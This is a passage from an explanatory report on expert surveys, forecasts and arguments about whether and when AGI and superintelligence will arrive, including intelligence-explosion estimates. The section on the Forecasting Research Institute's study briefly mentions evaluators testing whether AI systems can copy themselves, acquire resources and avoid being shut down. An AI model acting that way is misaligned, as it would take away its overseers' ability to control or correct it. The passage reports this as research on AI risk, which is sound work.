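A panel of 24 researchers produced AAAI's 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 475 people answered the accompanying survey, according to The Decoder. More than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun's view that larger language models alone will not reach human level.

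The question concerns only present methods, the last of the four senses of "possible". A researcher who thinks AGI needs a new kind of memory or a better way of learning would give the sceptical answer, even if she expected someone to invent it next year. The answers also depend on what counts as a current approach. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when companies had just begun to release models that reason at length before answering. A researcher could have counted these models as a current approach or as a new one.

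In a more recent online poll, held between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about both AGI and ASI. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. It defined ASI as a system that would considerably surpass the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields.

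Four of the 103 respondents (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be achieved, while 22.3% said that it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. If the respondents had been a random sample of AI researchers, the share of the whole field who think AGI is unachievable would probably be between about 1.5% and 10%. The sample was not random, so the true range is wider.

Respondents were less optimistic about ASI. Six people (5.9%) said it already exists, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it would take more than 25 years. Playtech gives no figure for those who think it will never exist. The three shares it does give add up to 39.2%, and some of the remaining 60.8% must have chosen other dates or said they didn't know, so the share who said "never" must be below 60.8%. The poll therefore cannot replace Etzioni's as evidence about how many experts rule out superintelligence.

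On methods, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% that they might be. For ASI, the share who thought a breakthrough necessary rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* Respondents who think a breakthrough is necessary may still expect one. Since only four respondents called AGI unachievable, at least 50 of the 54 who said it requires a breakthrough must think it is achievable or have no firm opinion.

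### The results side by side

The last column gives the answer closest to "never" in each survey.

| Survey | Answers | Subject of the question | Main result | Closest answer to "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical human | 50% chance by 2040 | 1.2% say that the chance will never reach 10% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | Superintelligence | 67.5% say in more than 25 years | 25% |
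| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,714 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% chance by 2047 | No figure |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 in the analysis | The same | 50% chance by 2042 | No figure |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 | Whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI | More than three-quarters say it is unlikely or very unlikely | Does not apply |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 264 in that round | Whether most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% chance, and a median year of 2050 if so | 20% chance that they will not |
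| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 | AGI | 22.3% say that it exists | 3.9% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | The same people | ASI | 69.6% say that it needs a breakthrough | No figure in the press reports |

The two closest figures, Müller and Bostrom's and the Cybernews figure for AGI, are both small. But they come from different groups surveyed 14 years apart, and neither group represents the whole field. Etzioni's figure is much higher, probably in part because he asked about superintelligence and gave respondents no way to express uncertainty.

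### Expectations beyond the human level

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be "vastly better than humans" at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The 30-year figure was 50% in the 2016 survey.

These answers can be combined with the date for HLMI. If there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance of vastly better machines within 30 years of it, the chance of vastly better machines by 2077 is at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. This estimate is rough because it mixes two kinds of average and assumes that the 60% applies whenever HLMI arrives. Still, it suggests that a typical respondent regards superintelligence as a serious possibility this century.

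People have confused these answers with answers about speed. Winikoff, an information scientist at the University of Otago, concluded in 2017 that people with relevant expertise are "generally skeptical of the possibility of superintelligence". He cited the 2016 survey's finding that explosive progress after HLMI was "possible but improbable". But someone can doubt that progress will be explosive and still expect superintelligence to arrive slowly. In the same survey, the median respondent gave even odds that vastly better machines would exist within 30 years of HLMI.

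Experts disagree about how fast progress would be. Grace and colleagues described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it an "even chance" of being broadly correct. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

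The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) generally discussed an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research. They disagreed widely about when it would happen and how quickly. Such interviews help explain what experts have in mind but can't show how common each opinion is.

### Who replies

Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in December 2024 replied. Low response rates leave room for large errors. For example, if 4% of respondents say "never" and 90% of those invited don't reply, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.4% (if none of the others would say "never") to 90.4% (if all of them would).

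The true error is probably far smaller. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. But this kind of comparison can cover only traits the team knows for everyone it invited, such as where they work, so it can't show whether people who think the whole subject is silly are more likely to delete the invitation.

Surveying only AI researchers may also bias the results towards optimism, because people who think machines can never be intelligent have less reason to enter the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential. A survey of philosophers or neuroscientists might get more answers of "never", although many of them would know less about what current systems can do.

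AI Impacts thinks its latest survey, answered in December 2024, includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where it finds respondents. The survey therefore leaves out many of the people with access to the newest unreleased models. But these people also have money and careers invested in AI, so including more of them would not necessarily make the results more accurate.

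In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America. A change in the mix of respondents could therefore shift the surveys' overall forecast even if nobody changed their mind.

### What respondents have in mind

Some respondents object to the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and later regretted it. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios did not make clear what the hypothetical AI would be able to do or when. His main concern was the questions about human extinction, but questions about superintelligence are vague in the same way. "Vastly better than humans" could mean a machine that wins every chess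 game or one that outperforms an entire research field.

Even specialists mix up the definitions. When *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey, it uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human. The survey question was actually about machines that beat workers at every task. A reader who relied on the review would think the respondents had given 2047 as the date for a much weaker machine.

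Definitions also explain part of the contrast between the two surveys from 2026. In the Cybernews poll, more than a fifth of respondents said that AGI already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave roughly a 20% chance that most of their panel would say AGI exists by 2039. The institute requires AGI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every desk job at a limited cost, so one person could consistently believe that AI already meets the first survey's definition but will not meet the institute's for 20 years.

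Finally, AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which rules out some of the ways AI might never arrive. Someone who expects governments to ban advanced AI permanently could still answer "2045" to AI Impacts, but on the institute's question she would give a lower chance of AGI before 2100 because of the ban. AI Impacts' wording is better for judging whether machines could be built, because it separates what researchers could achieve from whether disruptions will stop them.

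### How quickly the answers age

The latest survey answers from AI Impacts were more than 18 months old when it published them, and they predate every 2026 result that bears on the sceptics' predictions.

Some expectations from 2023 have already proved too cautious. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, and respondents gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. One of the six was solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, which mathematicians believe is correct.

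A forecast can go out of date while a survey is still open. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The longest so far was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the longest time had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert had predicted by the end of the year.

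## Why experts still disagree

Unlike anonymous survey respondents, people who argue about superintelligence in public usually give their reasons, so readers can see which of the four claims they dispute: that physics allows superintelligence, that a digital computer can implement it, that people can build it, or that current methods lead to it. Most well-known sceptics dispute only the last claim or the expected date.

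### Who holds which position

When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence on 22 October 2025, the signatories included Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Daily Beast counted more than 2,000 names, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks. The total has since reached 71,390. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found five Nobel laureates on the list.

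The signatories presumably take the first three claims seriously, since there is little point in prohibiting a machine that nobody could build. But signing doesn't commit anyone to a date or to the view that language models will lead to superintelligence. Most signatories have no special knowledge of AI, so the number of signatures is better evidence of public concern than of expert opinion.

In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and 20 co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, went further and argued that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) express the balance between growing research effort and harder problems as a number, *r*. It plays the same role as *λ*/*β* in the growth model above, so progress accelerates when *r* is above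 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

The paper is more cautious than that figure suggests. It says current productivity gains are below the threshold for an explosion, but probably approaching it. It also acknowledges that if experiments need proportionally more computing as models grow, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion.

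Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was less guarded in a late November 2026 post. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, according to Common Dreams, and he warned of a machine "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He also urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. The two statements are compatible if he means it will arrive unless companies change course.

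The sceptics' positions vary more.

| Sceptic | Main argument | Claim in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Erik Hoel | Trade-offs prevent any one mind from excelling at everything | All four, for superintelligence in the strict sense |
| Roger Penrose | The brain uses a process that no program can reproduce | A digital computer can realise it |
| Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith | Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as the brain | People can build it |
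| Melanie Mitchell | Success at narrow tasks is not a first step towards general intelligence | Present methods lead to it, at least soon |
| Emily Bender | Training on the form of language does not give a system meaning | Present methods lead to it |
| Gary Marcus | Neural networks need the help of symbolic programs to reason reliably | Present methods lead to it |
| Yann LeCun | Language models lack a model of the physical world | Present methods lead to it |

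Mitchell, a computer scientist, called her 2021 paper on the subject "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", which doesn't imply that it is impossible. LeCun's company is pursuing the approach he thinks will work. Marcus dismissed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives that year, as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. But he also recommends ways to build better AI. Bender is harder to place because she and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the terms of the question. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat "AI" as a marketing term that doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies.

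The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to the alarm with a flat denial: "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." Her claim is about whether superintelligence is coming rather than whether it is possible, and the post, as Common Dreams quotes it, cites no law of physics. The "responsible" sceptics whom Williams describes explicitly reject the idea that human abilities depend on mysterious mechanisms that machines could never replicate.

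### Three studies of the disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to help two opposed groups, 22 people in total, understand each other. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

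The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the two groups. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study.

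When the institute asked about the next thousand years instead, the groups' estimates were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics could hardly have answered this way if they thought powerful AI was impossible. Much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would become dangerous and how well people would respond.

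Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with AI safety ideas and their reactions to AI safety arguments. The experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas may cause concern, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them.

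Both studies mainly concern danger, so they are only indirect evidence about possibility. Fisher and Severini address the forecast by analysing published arguments instead of polling people. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. In their account, the camps disagree less about the technology than about whether intelligence must be biological, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what path technological progress takes over the long term. Their analysis interprets what the two camps have written, so it can't show how many people hold each view.

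### Different machines, different theories

Experts disagree partly because they use "superintelligence" to mean different machines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but the AI he describes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) is "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". A machine that only equalled those experts would not meet Good's definition or the Future of Life Institute's. Wang's machine would easily meet both. Someone could accept Patel's date and still think Wang's machine will never exist.

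Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study answered identical questions, and their medians still differed by a factor of more than 160.

People also disagree about what intelligence consists of. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks AI research can do without those abilities, because an AI company mostly wants to know which training method works best, whereas a mathematician wants to understand why a theorem is true. He believes that persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas can produce many advances like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. An AI researcher told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

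If Patel is right, systems with poor judgement about which questions are worth asking could still improve AI quickly. But the comparison with mathematics holds only if researchers can check an idea easily. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, in which case choosing the right experiment matters a great deal.

### Following a trend or asking for a mechanism

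Believers often argue from trends. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that a technological singularity was coming. He said the process that would cause it could not yet be predicted, but that this was "not important". Cal Newport is criticizing this kind of reasoning when he complains about sleight of hand.

Extrapolating from trends can go badly wrong. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In the inventor Ray Kurzweil's more careful version, each technology levels off but a successor starts a new, steeper curve. A critic can agree that this has happened many times and still question whether another successor is guaranteed.

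On the other hand, people who distrusted the trends have recently made worse forecasts. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Williams still thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, which is reasonable, but the superforecasters' error suggests this caution can go too far.

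The two sides also follow different trends. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The benchmarks imply that AI can do tasks, at 80% reliability, that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's data indicate and 41 times as long as Google's indicate. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. But Naam finds that the real-world figure is growing more slowly, so the delay would keep increasing.

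A single measurement can support very different forecasts. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a scenario in which the pace keeps rising, so that two years of progress take 12 months, then six, then three, then six weeks. That adds up to eight years of progress in about 22 months. If the pace instead stays at twice the old rate, the same period will bring less than four years of progress.

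### Training and temperament

Experts from different disciplines focus on different obstacles. Bender, a linguist, writes about meaning; Marcus, a cognitive scientist, writes about reasoning; and economists tend to look for bottlenecks. But an expert's discipline only weakly predicts their conclusions. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work in the same field, and LeCun now disagrees with the other two about how capable language models can become.

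Hinton has said that mood explains why some people are optimistic about the consequences of AI and others are pessimistic, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". But a gloomy person has no obvious reason to think that superintelligence is easier to build.

### Money and reputation

AI companies benefit when investors believe that superintelligence is near. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), it wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The statement could attract investors, but it also commits the company to expensive security measures. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, pointed out that a post by Wang, who runs the Meta laboratory trying to build superintelligence, did not offer to slow that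 work down.

Others suspect that the warnings are self-serving. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some alarmed executives of wanting regulation that would protect them from new competitors. He has invested in AI companies that such rules might hurt. Nonprofits have interests as well. METR needs Anthropic's permission to see the company's data, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic.

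Sceptics have interests at stake too. LeCun's company will look more valuable if language models stall, Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur, and anyone who has spent years predicting failure would be embarrassed to be wrong.

Both sides have incentives, so incentives are a poor guide to who is right. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told audiences in November 2026 that AI development should probably slow down now (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Pachocki and Clark put their names to a paper that urges governments to consider requiring companies like theirs to report on automated research, although large companies can bear the cost of reporting more easily than small ones.

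### People who changed their minds

Croxton's Defense One article *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) is about experts who think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. Rodriguez attributes the admission in the headline to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. After METR's report, he saw strong evidence for superintelligence within one to two years.

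Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains why a mere doubling had such an effect.

1. AI improves through more computing and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to do four to nine times as much work.
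3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the figure may now have to be about ten.

The result is sensitive to the second step. For example, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times as much labour (2.5<sup>2</sup>) if labour and experiments matter equally, but only about four times as much (2.5<sup>1.5</sup>) if labour has twice the weight of experiments.

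Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had said in advance that even a fourfold speed-up in labour was very unlikely. It added that evidence of one would cut the expected wait for fully automated coding from about four years to 1.3 years.

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. According to The Independent, they delayed their forecast for superintelligence to 2034 at the end of 2025, and their leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that things were going more slowly than in the scenario. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

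Patel also changed his view because of mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. The blog post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked forecasts that extend lines on graphs, but it now carries a 2026 note that reads "It looks like I was wrong!"

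These changes are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Several of the people who made them know each other well, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her post. Most were also reacting to a single report whose best evidence the public can't see. METR itself says much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. Ord argues that one model, Mythos, came from an unusually large training run and gave the scores a one-off boost, without which progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks why they needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

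Nearly all of these people already thought superintelligence was possible and changed their minds about when it would arrive. These revisions therefore provide little evidence about whether Penrose or Landgrebe and Smith are right. They are evidence against the idea that the disagreement is purely philosophical, because people shifted their forecasts by years in response to a new measurement.

### What would change each side's view

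Few people say in advance what evidence would persuade them. Entries marked "implied" follow from an argument the person or group has made. The rest are tests or conditions that someone has named.

| Point of dispute | What would move believers towards doubt | What would move sceptics towards belief |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a computer can realise a human-level mind | Evidence that thinking depends on an uncomputable process in the brain (implied) | For Penrose, a program that shows the understanding he thinks no program can have (implied) |
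| Whether people can build one | A proof of intractability that applies to human behaviour itself, not to arbitrary data (implied) | For Landgrebe and Smith, a way to model complex systems adequately (implied) |
| Whether present methods are enough | Skills learned on checkable problems fail to carry over to other work (implied) | For LeCun, a machine that learns to drive in about 20 hours, as a teenager does |
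| Whether AI research will speed itself up | For Chan and colleagues, evidence that experiments need proportionally more computing as models grow | For the author of Redwood Research's post, who expected slower progress, a fourfold speed-up in labour |
| Whether benchmarks reflect real work | The gap between benchmarks and companies' own tasks keeps widening (implied) | For Naam, real-world task lengths that grow as fast as the benchmarks imply (implied) |
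| Whether greater intelligence would achieve much more | AI levels off near the best humans at forecasting | For Narayanan and Kapoor, AI that clearly beats trained teams at forecasting elections |
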